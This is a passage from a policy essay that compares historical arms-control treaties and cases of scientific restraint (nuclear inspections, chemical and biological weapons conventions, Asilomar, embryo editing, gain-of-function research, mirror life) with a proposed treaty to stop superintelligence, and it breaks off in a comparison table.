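President Truman chose the financier Bernard Baruch to present the plan, and Baruch made it tougher. Violators would face swift punishment, and no country could use its Security Council veto to escape it. The process would start with a survey of Soviet uranium, and the United States would hand over its bombs only later. Five days after Baruch's speech, the Soviet delegate Andrei Gromyko proposed the opposite order. Countries would first ban atomic bombs and destroy existing ones within three months. They would only then consider how to make sure everyone obeyed, according to the Department of Energy's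 *Negotiating International Control*.

The order mattered because either side could have walked out halfway, and each government proposed the order that would leave it better off if the plan failed. If Baruch's version had collapsed after the survey, the United States would have kept its bombs and learned the Soviet Union's secrets. Zaidi and Dafoe call this a "hidden U.S. veto". If Gromyko's version had collapsed after three months, the United States would have had no bombs, and the Soviet Union could have continued its own project without inspectors.

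Taking turns making small concessions would not have solved this, because the United States could rebuild a bomb it had dismantled but the Soviet Union could not take back a secret it had revealed. Zaidi and Dafoe find it hard to imagine any monitoring that would have given the United States enough information without seeming to threaten the Soviet Union's existence.

Neither side changed its position in six months of talks. On 31 December 1946 the UN's atomic energy commission voted ten to none for Baruch's plan, but the Soviet Union and Poland abstained, and the plan could not work without the Soviet Union.

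Better diplomacy probably wouldn't have saved the Baruch Plan. Stalin had already committed himself to building a bomb and did not want foreign inspectors in the country. Many American officials thought their monopoly would last for years. General Leslie Groves, who had directed the American bomb project, compared Soviet industry with an ox cart. Two of the government's senior scientists had warned in 1944 that other countries might catch up within four years, and they were nearly right, as the Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949. Historians know much more about the American side of the talks than the Soviet side, so the judgement about Stalin is less certain than the one about Washington.

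The draft AI treaty by Scher and colleagues avoids the worst of Baruch's problem, because the United States and China would declare their chip clusters on the same timetable. But each would still give its rival a list of sites it could sabotage if the treaty collapsed.

### The Non-Proliferation Treaty

By 1968 five countries had tested nuclear weapons. President Kennedy had warned a few years earlier that 15 to 25 might have them in the 1970s. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), the five promised to pursue disarmament and the other members promised not to acquire nuclear weapons. The treaty now has 191 members, according to the United Nations' *Eleventh NPT Review Conference*. India, Israel and Pakistan never joined, and all three built bombs.

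The treaty relies on the difficulty of obtaining the right material. Only about 0.7 per cent of natural uranium is uranium-235, the kind that can sustain a nuclear explosion, and bomb makers want about 90 per cent. Raising the proportion, which is called enrichment, takes a large and expensive plant. SIPRI's *Nuclear arms control, non-proliferation* calls this difficulty the "technical chokepoint" on which the treaty is based. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) count and weigh each country's uranium and plutonium to see if any is missing.

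Far fewer countries have built nuclear weapons than Kennedy feared. In *When Did (and Didn't) States Proliferate?*, Bleek (2017) counts 31 countries that at least explored a nuclear weapons programme, 17 that started one (16 in another summary of the study) and 10 that obtained a usable weapon. Maas writes on Verfassungsblog that countries abandoned most of the roughly 31 to 38 programmes they undertook or considered. Six of the ten countries had their weapons by 1970, 25 years after the first test. The other four obtained theirs in the 56 years since, and of those four, only North Korea had joined the treaty beforehand.

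But the treaty was only partly responsible. The United States also promised to defend allies such as West Germany and Japan, which gave them less reason to want their own bombs, and put heavy pressure on Taiwan and South Korea to end their weapons programmes. Of the 17 countries Bleek counts as having started a programme, 10 succeeded. The treaty has worked best with governments that could be persuaded they didn't need the bomb.

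#### Iraq's hidden programme

Iraq joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1969 and later tried to build a bomb. IAEA inspectors visited twice a year, but they saw only the facilities Iraq had declared, which took up little more than a quarter of its main nuclear site. Thorne (1992), a former inspector, describes in *IAEA nuclear inspections in Iraq* how inspectors uncovered the program after Iraq lost the Gulf War in 1991 and the Security Council gave them much wider powers.

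At Tarmiya, which Iraq said was a transformer factory, the inspectors noticed a supply of far more electricity than such a factory would need. Reconnaissance photographs then showed Iraqis digging up large discs elsewhere. The discs were magnets for enriching uranium by a method that the United States had abandoned in the 1940s. When inspectors arrived without warning at a military camp, guards held them at the gate while nearly a hundred heavy vehicles left by a back exit. Two inspectors drove after the convoy and others photographed the equipment.

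Iraq eventually admitted to almost 400 tonnes of natural uranium that it had never reported. That much uranium contains about 2.8 tonnes of uranium-235, and the IAEA assumes that about 25 kilograms is enough for a bomb. Extracting half of the uranium-235 would have given Iraq enough for more than 50 bombs.

The inspectors had first looked for centrifuges, the modern way to enrich uranium, and Thorne warns against ruling out a method because it seems obsolete. An AI treaty could fail in a similar way if inspectors watched only for large pretraining runs while a country made progress through reinforcement learning.

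In 1997 the IAEA introduced the Additional Protocol, under which countries give inspectors more information and wider access so that they can look for undeclared activities. The protocol is voluntary, as the Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung, a German political foundation, points out. The IAEA already had the right to demand "special inspections" of suspicious sites, but it has hardly ever done so, because a demand can start a diplomatic crisis. Kelley (2023) argues in *Verifying Nuclear Disarmament* that the agency has in effect lost this right by not using it. He took part in weapons inspections in Iraq, Libya and South Africa, and one of his main lessons is that inspectors who give up a power rarely get it back.

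South Africa is the only country that hid a bomb programme and succeeded in building a bomb, according to the political scientist Vipin Narang, quoted in MIT's *A look at how countries go nuclear*. It built seven nuclear devices outside the treaty, dismantled them by 1991, and then invited the IAEA to check. The inspectors could account for the nuclear material, but South Africa had already destroyed most of the records and much of the evidence about the weapons. An AI company that deleted a dangerous model before inspectors arrived would leave them with even less to check, because there would be no material to account for.

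Successful inspections do not always reassure a rival. By 2003 the IAEA had thoroughly documented that Iraq no longer had a nuclear programme, but the United States and its allies invaded anyway. A government may hesitate to open its data centres if proving that it has complied with a treaty won't protect it.

#### North Korea and Iran

North Korea joined the NPT in 1985. In 1992 the IAEA found evidence that the country had separated more plutonium than it admitted, according to the Arms Control Association's *More Than A Decade of U.S.-North Korean Nuclear Tensions*. In 1993 the agency demanded special inspections of two waste stores, and North Korea responded by announcing that it would leave the treaty. It agreed in 1994 to freeze its plutonium programme in return for aid, but that deal collapsed in 2002. North Korea declared its withdrawal from the treaty in January 2003 and tested a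 bomb in 2006. The Security Council imposed sanctions after that test and again after a second in 2009, according to the International Peace Institute's *North Korea and the NPT* (2010). By November 2021 North Korea had carried out six tests and had an estimated 40 to 50 warheads.

In this case, the inspectors detected the problem 14 years before the first test. That gave other governments time to negotiate, offer aid and threaten force, but none of it worked. An AI treaty might give them much less time, because a few thousand hidden chips could finish a prohibited training run in about a week.

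North Korea also kept the reactor and the expertise it had acquired as a member. The draft AI treaty tries to prevent this by requiring any country that leaves to give up its large clusters, but someone would have to enforce that against a government that had just stopped cooperating.

Inspectors can lose access to nuclear material when other countries use force, as happened in Iran. Israel and the United States bombed Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025 and attacked the country again in February 2026. *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (Associated Press, 2026) reports that the IAEA has been unable to check Iran's 440.9 kilograms of uranium, enriched to as much as 60 per cent, since the first strikes. The agency's guidelines call for a check every month. At 60 per cent, the stock contains about 265 kilograms of uranium-235, which is consistent with the IAEA director's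 estimate that Iran could make up to ten bombs from it. The agency also does not know the exact location of a newer enrichment plant that it was about to visit when the bombing started.

Iran now refuses to discuss new inspections while it is under threat of attack, and in late November a senior member of its parliament said that bills to leave the NPT were ready, according to the Russian magazine Profile. The bombing badly damaged the programme, but inspectors lost track of the most dangerous material as a result. Scher and colleagues would allow members to bomb an illegal AI project as a last resort. If that destroyed the building but not every copy of the model, inspectors could also lose track of the remaining copies, which would be much easier to hide than uranium.

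#### The nuclear powers

Rival nuclear powers have sometimes let each other inspect their missile sites closely. Under a 1987 treaty, the United States and the Soviet Union destroyed almost 2,700 missiles, and inspectors from each country spent 13 years watching the gates of a missile factory in the other. This is the best precedent for stationing American and Chinese inspectors in each other's data centres. But both sides had other missiles that could do the same job as the ones they destroyed, and the United States left the treaty in 2019 after accusing Russia of cheating.

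The last treaty limiting the two countries' nuclear arsenals, New START, has also expired. In May 2026, NPT members failed for the third review conference in a row to agree on a final document. Flatoff and Kimball (2026) write in *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* that the five recognised nuclear powers worked together to remove specific commitments to reduce their weapons. Most of the other members have kept their promise not to acquire nuclear weapons, and many are losing patience.

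### Biological and chemical weapons

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 has no inspectors. The United States had already given up its biological weapons in 1969, partly because its officials thought the weapons had little military value, and it was willing to accept a ban it could not check. A member that suspected another of cheating could complain to the Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

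The Soviet Union helped draft the Biological Weapons Convention and then greatly expanded its own biological weapons programme. Tens of thousands of people worked on it, many of them in institutes that claimed to make vaccines and other civilian products. In 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people, but Soviet officials blamed bad meat. Western governments learned the scale of the programme only after a senior scientist defected in 1989. President Yeltsin admitted that the programme existed in 1992, and nobody was punished.

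No one had the right even to visit Sverdlovsk, though inspections might not have found everything, because a plant that makes vaccines can also grow anthrax. Some Soviet scientists later said they had assumed that the Americans were secretly doing the same, and without inspections the United States had no good way to show that it was not. Members spent years negotiating an inspection system, but the United States rejected the draft in 2001, arguing that it would miss cheats and expose companies' secrets, objections that an AI treaty would also face.

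The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 is much stronger. Members declare their stockpiles and destroy them while inspectors watch, and inspectors also visit private chemical factories. By July 2023 members had destroyed all the chemical agents they had declared, more than 72,000 tonnes. This is probably the greatest success of any treaty that bans a whole class of weapons.

The Chemical Weapons Convention didn't end chemical attacks. Syria joined in 2013, after a sarin attack near Damascus killed hundreds of people, and handed over about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals. In 2017 its air force dropped sarin on the town of Khan Shaykhun and killed more than 80 people, according to investigators from the UN and the treaty's organisation. Russia vetoed an extension of their work. Members then gave the organisation the power to name attackers itself, and in 2021 they suspended Syria's voting rights.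 In 2018 attackers used a nerve agent called Novichok in the English town of Salisbury. Britain blamed Russia, which denied responsibility. Russia had recently finished destroying its declared stockpile.

Inspectors could confirm that Syria had destroyed the weapons it declared, but they couldn't be sure that it had declared everything. Under the chemical treaty, any member can ask for a challenge inspection of a suspicious site in another country, and it goes ahead unless three-quarters of the organisation's executive council votes within 12 hours to stop it. The draft AI treaty could usefully adopt this rule, because it would currently let the United States or China block an inspection alone. But no member has ever asked for a challenge inspection, presumably for the same diplomatic reasons that have discouraged the IAEA.

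The chemical treaty also shows how to write rules for things that don't exist yet. It defines a chemical weapon by its purpose, so any toxic chemical counts unless someone has it for a permitted use and in an amount that suits that use. Inspectors use separate lists to know which chemicals to look for. Novichok agents were not on the lists until 2020, but using them as weapons was already illegal. A similar AI law could ban dangerous systems in general and use compute thresholds only to decide where to inspect. But purpose is a poor test for AI, because a company might build a dangerous system while aiming only to sell a useful product.

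### Early bans on orbital, seabed and laser weapons

Some treaties banned weapons before armies had used them much, or at all. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 forbids countries to put nuclear weapons in orbit, and the Seabed Treaty of 1971 forbids them to fix nuclear weapons to the ocean floor. No country is known to have done either. A 1995 protocol bans lasers designed to blind people permanently, and no army has used them widely since.

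These cases are less encouraging because governments mostly didn't want the weapons badly, and they gave up very little by banning them when they had better options. A missile on the ground can reach another continent in about half an hour, while a bomb in orbit passes over its target only at certain times and is hard to maintain. A submarine can move and hide, unlike a launcher on the seabed.

From 1969 to 1983 the Soviet Union deployed missiles that could enter a low orbit and come down before completing a full circle, so that they could approach the United States from the south and avoid its radars. The American government accepted that this did not break the Outer Space Treaty, which bans nuclear weapons in orbit. In 2024 the United States said that Russia was developing a nuclear weapon to destroy satellites from orbit, and Russia vetoed a Security Council resolution that would have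 reaffirmed the ban. If the accusation is correct, the treaty may soon be tested for the first time against a weapon that a government wants to put in orbit.

Blinding lasers are slightly better evidence. A Chinese state company was offering one for sale in 1995, and the United States had its own laser weapons programmes, so there was some demand. The Red Cross campaigned for a ban, arguing that the weapon was cruel, and governments agreed within a few years. But they kept the lasers that mattered more to them, such as those that temporarily dazzle people or damage cameras and sights.

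The absence of a banned weapon is stronger evidence that early bans work if someone would probably have built the weapon without the ban. Suppose a person starts out thinking there is an even chance that early bans work, meaning that they always stop the weapon. If there was a 90 per cent chance that nobody would have built seabed weapons anyway, their absence should raise that person's confidence only from 50 to about 53 per cent. If that chance had been only 20 per cent, their absence would raise it to about 83 per cent. Most existing early bans are closer to the first case and so provide weaker evidence.

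Superintelligence seems closer to the attractive kind of weapon, since companies are spending hundreds of billions of dollars a year on more capable AI. Supporters of a ban can reasonably reply that a superintelligence nobody could control would be useless to its owner. If they could convince governments of that, governments would see superintelligence as more like a missile launcher on the seabed. Scher and colleagues rely on a version of this argument when they expect other countries to join their treaty after learning about the risks. The argument depends on persuading the people most confident that they can control the system, who are often the people building it.

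### Chips compared with uranium

Many AI proposals borrow from nuclear treaties, and *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw nuclear lessons for AI. Their most practical lesson is to control a scarce physical input. For AI, chips play the role of enriched uranium, because an ambitious project needs many of them and few factories can make them. In one of the works, Baker argues that AI verification could be about as manageable as nuclear verification if inspectors focused on chips and developed the methods in advance.

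But chips are harder to find than uranium because they are not radioactive. Their purpose is also harder to identify. A laboratory can easily tell the fuel in Iran's Bushehr power station, which is 4.5 per cent uranium-235, from the 90 per cent a bomb maker wants, although enriching uranium to 4.5 per cent is already well over half of the work of reaching 90. An AI chip is the same whether its owner uses it to study proteins or to train a forbidden model, so inspectors have to find out how the owner is using it.

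A more serious difference is that AI models can be copied. When Libya gave up its weapons programme in 2003, inspectors found drawings and instructions for a bomb, which had come from Pakistan and surprised Western intelligence agencies. Libya still could not make a bomb, because it lacked the enriched uranium. A stolen file of model weights is more like a stolen bomb, since the thief can run it on a fairly small number of chips. Sastry and colleagues, in a work included in Hatz's review, note that published weights have no direct nuclear parallel and could undermine controls on hardware. Chip controls are therefore better for preventing the creation of a dangerous model than for containing one that already exists.

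Private companies lead AI development, whereas governments funded and ran the early nuclear programmes. The chemical weapons treaty is a better guide to regulating companies, because its inspectors enter private factories and the chemical industry helped design its rules. But chemical companies made their money from plastics, medicines and fertilisers, so they lost almost nothing when governments banned nerve gas. A ban on more capable AI would block the product that AI companies and their investors are counting on.

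Rival countries may also find it harder to decide that their AI is capable enough than to decide that they have enough nuclear weapons. Zaidi and Dafoe point out that extra nuclear weapons add little once a country has enough to retaliate after any attack, but they see no obvious point at which more capable AI would stop being useful. Boudreaux, another author in the review, thinks the NPT became possible only when the two superpowers could destroy each other and shared an interest in stopping other countries from getting nuclear weapons. The United States and China have not reached any similar understanding about AI.

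Hatz concludes that nuclear history is valuable even where it does not provide a model to copy, because it supplies ideas for thinking about rivalry, examples of what to avoid, and evidence that leaders once took very ambitious proposals seriously. This conclusion seems right but modest. Hatz also selected only works that draw lessons from the nuclear case, so the sample was unlikely to include people who consider the comparison useless.

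### Preventing the first one

The NPT has slowed the spread of a weapon that already existed, but stopping the first superintelligence would require governments to prevent something nobody has built. If the first one could cause a permanent disaster, limiting the technology to ten owners would not protect against that.

Governments missed two good chances to stop a major nuclear weapon before anyone had tested it. In 1944 the Danish physicist Niels Bohr met Churchill and Roosevelt and urged them to tell the Soviet Union about the atomic bomb and begin talks on controlling it. They did not, and the United States tested the bomb the following July.

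The other chance concerned the hydrogen bomb, which is far more powerful than the atomic bomb. In 1952 a panel of government advisers chaired by Oppenheimer suggested postponing the first test and seeking an agreement with the Soviet Union that neither country would test one. Such a ban would have been unusually easy to check, because no country could rely on an untested design and others could detect so large an explosion from far away. The United States went ahead with its test in November 1952, and the Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1955. The proposal came late and during the Korean War, so it was hardly a fair trial of the idea. But its failure suggests that good verification is not enough when governments want the weapon and expect their rival to build it.

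A ban on superintelligence would have one political advantage over the NPT and the Baruch Plan. Nobody has a superintelligence, so no country would have to give one up or accept that others could keep theirs. The United States has more chips and better models than China, but both could promise the same thing on the same day.

Governments deciding about superintelligence would have only forecasts, experiments and incidents like those of July 2026 to persuade them. The evidence was far stronger in 1946. When Baruch spoke at the UN that year, the world already knew what had happened to Hiroshima, and the United States and the Soviet Union still could not agree on who should go first.

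## Technologies that scientists and societies held back

Some people think nobody could have stopped the first atomic bomb, because nobody can stop a technology that is useful enough. The founders of Mechanize, a startup that wants to automate all work, made the strongest recent version of this claim in *The future of AI is already written* (2025). They argue that people will invent roughly the same things in roughly the same order whatever anyone decides. In their view, the only real choice about AI is whether to hasten it or wait for someone else to build it.

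The Mechanize founders' main evidence is that inventors often reach the same idea independently. Kevin Kelly's *Progression of the Inevitable* made this argument earlier, with a long list of examples. Three people came up with decimal fractions, five with the electric telegraph, and two predicted Neptune's existence in the same year. The Mechanize founders add that the Aztecs and the Spanish, after 10,000 years apart, both had irrigation, street grids, tax officials and standing armies.

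Several countries gave up nuclear power, which looks like a counterexample. The founders answer that a country can easily give up a technology that has good substitutes, and coal can replace nuclear power. They think the real test is a technology with no substitute, such as nuclear weapons. They argue that attempts to prevent such a technology will fail if it offers "quick, overwhelming economic or military advantages", and they expect AI to offer both.

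The list of simultaneous inventions shows that several people will often have an idea once it becomes feasible, but it can't show that somebody always builds it, because the list contains only things that somebody invented. Drago (2025), in *Technocalvinism*, points out that the Aztecs put wheels on toys but never on carts. He also objects that nothing could disprove the claim that somebody always builds a feasible technology, because its defenders can always say that an abandoned technology wasn't decisive. Kulveit adds that the claim leaves out the possibility that humanity will get better at acting together.

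The founders also concede more than their title suggests. They accept that people may be able to delay a technology or regulate its use, and deny only that people can permanently give up a decisive one. But Amodei wants a delay of a year or two, and even the 2025 statement on superintelligence would lift its prohibition once scientists and the public were satisfied.

They also admit that human cloning seems to be "a genuine counterexample", but ask readers to consider the timescale. Scientists cloned Dolly the sheep in 1996. Greely (2020), in *Human reproductive cloning*, finds it curious that nobody has tried to clone a person, although it is technically possible. By 2020, biologists had known for almost seven years that they could clone human embryos, and many countries Greely looked at had never banned cloned babies. Karpf, in *the myth of technological inevitability*, gives more mundane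 reasons: Dolly took 277 attempts, a young scientist who joined a human cloning project would never get another job, and hardly anyone would pay for the result. The thirty years since Dolly are short in the history of technology, but far longer than the pause on AI that most of its supporters are asking for.

### Recombinant DNA

In 1971 Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, planned to put DNA from a monkey virus into a kind of bacteria that lives in the human gut. The virus caused tumours in hamsters. Another biologist telephoned him to ask what would happen if the bacteria escaped, and Berg put off the experiment. Two years later Stanley Cohen and Herbert Boyer found a much easier way to move genes into bacteria, and it became clear that many laboratories would soon use it.

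In July 1974 Berg and ten colleagues, including Cohen and Boyer, asked biologists everywhere, in a published letter, to put off experiments that would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins, and experiments that would insert DNA from animal viruses. The group had no legal power, but nobody is known to have broken the pause.

Biologists' voluntary pause on some gene-splicing experiments lasted about seven months. In February 1975 some 140 people, most of them biologists, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California and replaced the pause with rules that became stricter as the estimated risk rose. Researchers could do the safest experiments on an ordinary bench. Riskier ones needed sealed laboratories and bacteria too weak to survive outside them, and the meeting asked biologists to keep postponing a few, such as copying genes from the most dangerous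 germs. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds much American medical research, turned these rules into guidelines in 1976 and made them a condition of its grants. It began relaxing them a few years later, when the feared harms had not appeared.

People often cite Asilomar as proof that scientists can restrain themselves, and it is a fairly good example. The experiments were easy to define, and the scientists who called for the pause were the ones who wanted to do them. But they gave up little by pausing, because the technique was about a year old and nobody was selling anything made with it. Boyer co-founded the biotechnology company Genentech in 1976. The following year, a San Francisco team racing to copy the rat insulin gene used a piece of bacterial DNA that NIH had not yet certified, then destroyed the results and started again. The pause also did not extend to the secret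 Soviet weapons programme, which was then adopting the same methods.

The guidelines are still in force, but NIH may soon replace them. Its *Request for Comment* (2026), issued in August, proposes a policy that covers all biohazards and relaxes the rules for low-risk work. Compliance would remain a condition of NIH funding, so the policy would still not bind a company that takes no NIH money.

### Edited embryos

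From about 2012, CRISPR, a tool that cuts DNA at a chosen place, made it much easier to edit human embryos. A child who grows from an edited embryo can pass the change on to descendants. In December 2015 the organisers of an international summit said it would be irresponsible to start a pregnancy with an edited embryo until scientists had settled the safety questions and society broadly agreed to it. In the same month Congress barred the FDA from considering any application to try it, and it has repeatedly renewed that ban.

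He Jiankui, a scientist in Shenzhen, ignored the summit. In November 2018 he announced the birth of twin girls whose embryos he had edited to resist HIV, although doctors had safer ways to protect them from their father's infection. A third edited child was born later. A Chinese court sentenced He to three years in prison. Several American scientists had known about his plans but none raised the alarm publicly, which shows that members of a small community may know about a violation in advance and still keep quiet to stay out of trouble.

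The breach strengthened the norm for a time. In 2019, 18 scientists called for a worldwide moratorium on edited babies, and China later made the practice a crime. In 2020, Baylis, Darnovsky and colleagues counted 75 countries that prohibited it, a few with exceptions. By the end of 2025, nobody else had announced an edited baby.

Private money has since gone into this research. A company called Preventive launched in 2025 with about $30 million to study whether embryo editing can be safe. Another, Origin Genomics of New York, hopes to show that correcting disease genes in embryos does more good than harm (Stein, 2026, *This startup wants to prove gene-editing embryos is safe*). Meanwhile, researchers had edited human embryos at the single-cell stage, and other scientists worried about where that would lead (Tangermann, 2026, *Scientists Concerned Latest Gene Editing of Human Embryos Could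 "Open the Floodgates"*).

The restraint on gene-edited babies has survived partly because most couples who carry a genetic disease can instead test several embryos and choose a healthy one. It has also rested heavily on concerns about safety, which weaken each time the tools improve. If the companies succeed in making editing safe, governments will have to decide whether they still object to it.

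### Gain-of-function research

In gain-of-function research, scientists alter a germ to make it more infectious or more harmful, usually to learn how it might change naturally. In 2011 two teams altered bird flu so that it could spread through the air between ferrets, which catch flu much as people do. In January 2012 flu researchers agreed to stop such work for 60 days, but the pause lasted a year.

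In the summer of 2014, American laboratory staff may have breathed in live anthrax, and someone found forgotten vials of smallpox in an NIH building. After these accidents, the White House paused federal funding that October for experiments likely to make influenza, SARS or MERS more dangerous. The pause halted 21 projects, but NIH later exempted 10 of them. In December 2017 the government lifted the pause and set up a panel to review such proposals in advance.

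The rules have changed several times since. The Biden administration wrote a broader policy that was due to take effect on 6 May 2025. The day before, President Trump ordered a replacement within 120 days and suspended funding for dangerous work in the meantime. The deadline passed without a new policy. Bryce Nickels, a geneticist who had advised NIH on the drafts, told Reason (2025) that there was no practical reason for the delay.

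The replacement, the *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), came more than ten months late, in July. It bans federal funding for research that is meant to produce, or has a substantial risk of producing, any of seven results, such as a germ that spreads more easily or escapes a vaccine, if the consequences for society could be serious. Scientists must declare in writing whether their work might qualify. An independent board reviews borderline projects, normally within 90 days, and may audit up to a quarter of the declarations that a project is harmless. A scientist who fails to report dangerous results can lose federal funding for up to five years.

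Even some people who wanted tighter rules fear the wording is too vague, according to SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (2026). The American Society for Microbiology told CIDRAP that the government should invest in safer laboratories instead of risking a ban on research that helps treat disease. The vagueness is hard to avoid because nobody knows for certain what an experiment will produce until someone does it. Lawmakers who want to ban dangerous AI research have the same difficulty.

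The policy gives the agencies 180 days, until January 2027, to write their own rules, though *New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research* (Cobb, 2026) puts the deadline at 120 days. Projects that NIH paused in 2025 stay suspended until its rules are ready.

The largest gap is privately funded research. The U.S. Government acknowledges in the policy that it would need a new law to stop such work. For now, a university that takes federal funds must report these projects, while a company that takes none is only encouraged to follow the rules. The policy also does not cover most research done purely on computers, including the use of software to design new germs, until someone proposes to make one.

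### Mirror life

Many molecules in living things could exist in two mirror-image forms, like a left and a right hand. Every known organism uses the same set, with left-handed amino acids in its proteins and right-handed sugars in its DNA. A mirror bacterium would have both reversed. The human immune system and the viruses that prey on bacteria recognise their targets largely by shape, so they might not detect it. In *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life*, Kalra, Crawford and colleagues (2026) warn that even a few such bacteria might spread widely, cause fatal infections and irreversibly damage nature.

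Nobody has made one. Glickstein (2026), in *A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life*, estimates that scientists might manage it in 10 to 30 years.

A letter in the journal *Science* raised the danger of mirror cells in 1992, and a magazine article did so again in 2010, according to *Opening remarks*, a workshop talk (Smith, 2025). Neither seems to have had much effect. In 2019 the American government awarded two grants totaling nearly $4 million to scientists who wanted to design and build mirror cells (Congressional Research Service, 2025).

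Restraint came after people in the field examined the risk. In December 2024, 38 scientists published a warning about mirror life (CNRS Le journal, *Alerte à la biologie miroir*). Some of them had been working towards creating it before they decided against it. They asked for a moratorium on its creation until there is "compelling evidence for reassurance" (quoted in Congressional Research Service, *Mirror Life*). The signatories don't believe that anyone is now trying to make mirror bacteria (The Biologist, *Danger in the mirror*). The American policy of July 2026 supports their position by classing the creation of mirror organisms as dangerous research and barring federal money for it.

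Mirror life is probably the closest parallel to the case for stopping superintelligence. Kalra and colleagues argue that containment might become impossible as soon as the first experiment succeeds, and that there would be few reliable warnings beforehand. In that case, neither waiting to react nor adjusting the rules as evidence came in would work. They want the United States to promise never to make mirror life, even if it suspects that another country is trying to, and to work openly with China because secrecy would create suspicion. Neither the United States nor China has made such a promise about superintelligence.

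The biologists had an easier decision, though. "Pretty much everyone agrees" that making mirror life is a terrible idea, the synthetic biologist John Glass says in Ireland (2026), *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'*, but there is no such agreement about superintelligence. A mirror bacterium also has few uses that would justify the danger. Scientists disagree about the steps leading up to it. Single mirror molecules may make good medicines, partly because the body breaks them down slowly, and chemists want to keep making larger ones. A National Academies workshop therefore discussed how to govern the milestones on the way to a mirror bacterium. Stopping research early would mean giving up safe drugs, but stopping only when the organism is nearly finished would leave a rogue laboratory little to invent.

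So far, following the moratorium has required little sacrifice from anyone. It will be harder to follow if a mirror drug makes a lot of money and the next useful step brings its maker close to creating a living mirror cell.

### Geoengineering and challenge trials

The research group AI Impacts looked for technologies that promised enormous benefits but that people pursued slowly or not at all. It studied three in detail, and the estimates of value come from its *Incentivized technologies not pursued*.

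| Technology | Estimated value given up | Who held it back |
|---|---|---|
| Geoengineering | $1 trillion to $10 trillion a year by mid-century | Climate scientists and environmental groups |
| Nuclear power | $1 billion to $10 billion and 1,000 to 10,000 lives a year | Governments, under pressure from local protests that grew into national movements |
| Human challenge trials | $1 trillion to $10 trillion and 100,000 to 1 million lives during the covid pandemic | Ethics boards and drug companies |

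The best-known form of geoengineering would spray reflective particles into the upper atmosphere to cool the planet, at perhaps $1 billion to $10 billion a year. It would repay its cost about a thousand times over by these estimates. Opponents have blocked most of the small outdoor experiments that would test its safety, and then cited the lack of evidence that it is safe. The subject was nearly taboo in the field until a prominent article appeared in 2006. Papers on it then increased more than twentyfold in two years, which suggests that a few respected scientists can weaken a taboo as well as maintain one.

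Opposition to solar geoengineering has continued to stop university experiments. Harvard researchers planned to test their equipment on a balloon over Sweden in 2021 but called it off after Indigenous and environmental groups objected, and they abandoned the whole project in 2024. Opponents have had less success against companies and government funders. An American startup, Make Sunsets, began releasing balloons of sulphur dioxide in 2022 and selling "cooling credits", and Mexico announced a ban after some were launched from its territory. In 2025 a British government agency committed about £57 million to geoengineering research, including small outdoor tests, and the startup Stardust raised $60 million. Florida banned geoengineering the same year. Nobody has yet tried to cool the planet on a scale that would matter, but experiments can now go ahead despite academic disapproval.

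In a human challenge trial, doctors give volunteers a vaccine and then deliberately infect them, so they don't have to wait for people to catch the disease naturally. AI Impacts thinks such trials might have brought covid vaccines forward by more than a month. But the first study that deliberately infected people with covid began in Britain in early 2021, after regulators had already approved several vaccines. The reluctance to run such trials goes back to scandals such as the Tuskegee study, in which American officials left Black men with syphilis untreated for decades. In response, Congress passed a law in 1974 that led to today's ethics boards, which have the same reasons for caution as drug regulators.

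AI Impacts admits that both examples are weaker than the huge numbers make them seem, because it is unclear who could have collected the money. A cooler planet benefits everyone, including those who paid nothing, and Pfizer would have sold about as many doses whether its vaccine arrived in November or December. So no company had to turn down a fortune, even though society gave up a great deal. The estimates are also very loose. In its written summary, AI Impacts puts the lives lost for lack of challenge trials at "many thousands", but in its table it gives at least 100,000.

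### Counting what nobody built

Maas looked much further back. His survey on Verfassungsblog counts any decision to hold off indefinitely from developing a technology, or at least from using it, and it also includes long delays. The reasons he finds are remarkably varied:

- English investors stayed away from mechanical sawmills for centuries because they wrongly believed that Parliament had banned them.
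- Electric cars held an equal share of the American market in the 1900s, then lost it partly because buyers thought petrol cars more manly.
- The physicist Edward Teller proposed a bomb about 670,000 times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima, and nobody built it.
- The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union all gave up radiological weapons, which would have spread "death dust".
- A Soviet committee cancelled OGAS, an early version of the internet.
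- In the early 1990s the American defence research agency DARPA ended a ten-year programme to build machines that think.

Maas thinks most people underestimate how common restraint is, because weapons that nobody built get little attention, if anyone recorded them at all. When historians find such a case, they tend to assume that the idea would never have worked and that governments would otherwise have raced to build it.

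Sometimes that assumption is correct, and this creates the opposite bias. A list of abandoned technologies will contain many that people dropped because they didn't work or weren't worth the money. Engineers never found a practical way to shield the crew of a nuclear-powered aircraft from the reactor. The United States put hundreds of millions of copper needles into orbit to reflect radio signals, another case on Maas's list, but communications satellites soon did the job better. Teller's bomb would have been far too big to be useful.

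A hypothetical example shows how far the two biases can distort estimates of restraint. Suppose engineers seriously consider 100 dangerous technologies, and 60 of them would never have worked or been profitable. Of the other 40, people build 30 and deliberately hold back 10, so the true rate of restraint is 25 per cent. Someone who treats every unbuilt technology as a case of restraint will put the rate at 70 per cent. Someone who knows about all 30 that were built but only 2 of the 10 held back will put it at about 6 per cent.

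Nobody knows how often promising technologies are held back, so the length of Maas's list is little guide to the odds for AI. The list does show that governments and scientists have given up promising technologies, and for many reasons besides fear. Maas calls restraint a backup strategy.

DARPA's thinking machines show that decisions to hold back a technology may not last. Other people took up the idea with better methods and more computing power, and several of the world's largest companies are now pursuing it.

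### How AI differs

A few conditions recur in the cases where scientists or governments held back.

| Case | Small expert group | Public money | No early profit | Strong norm | Accident beforehand |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA, 1974 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Embryo editing | Yes, at first | Partly | Yes, until recently | Yes | No |
| Gain-of-function research | Yes | Yes | Yes | Disputed | Yes |
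| Mirror life | Yes | Mostly | Yes | Yes | No |
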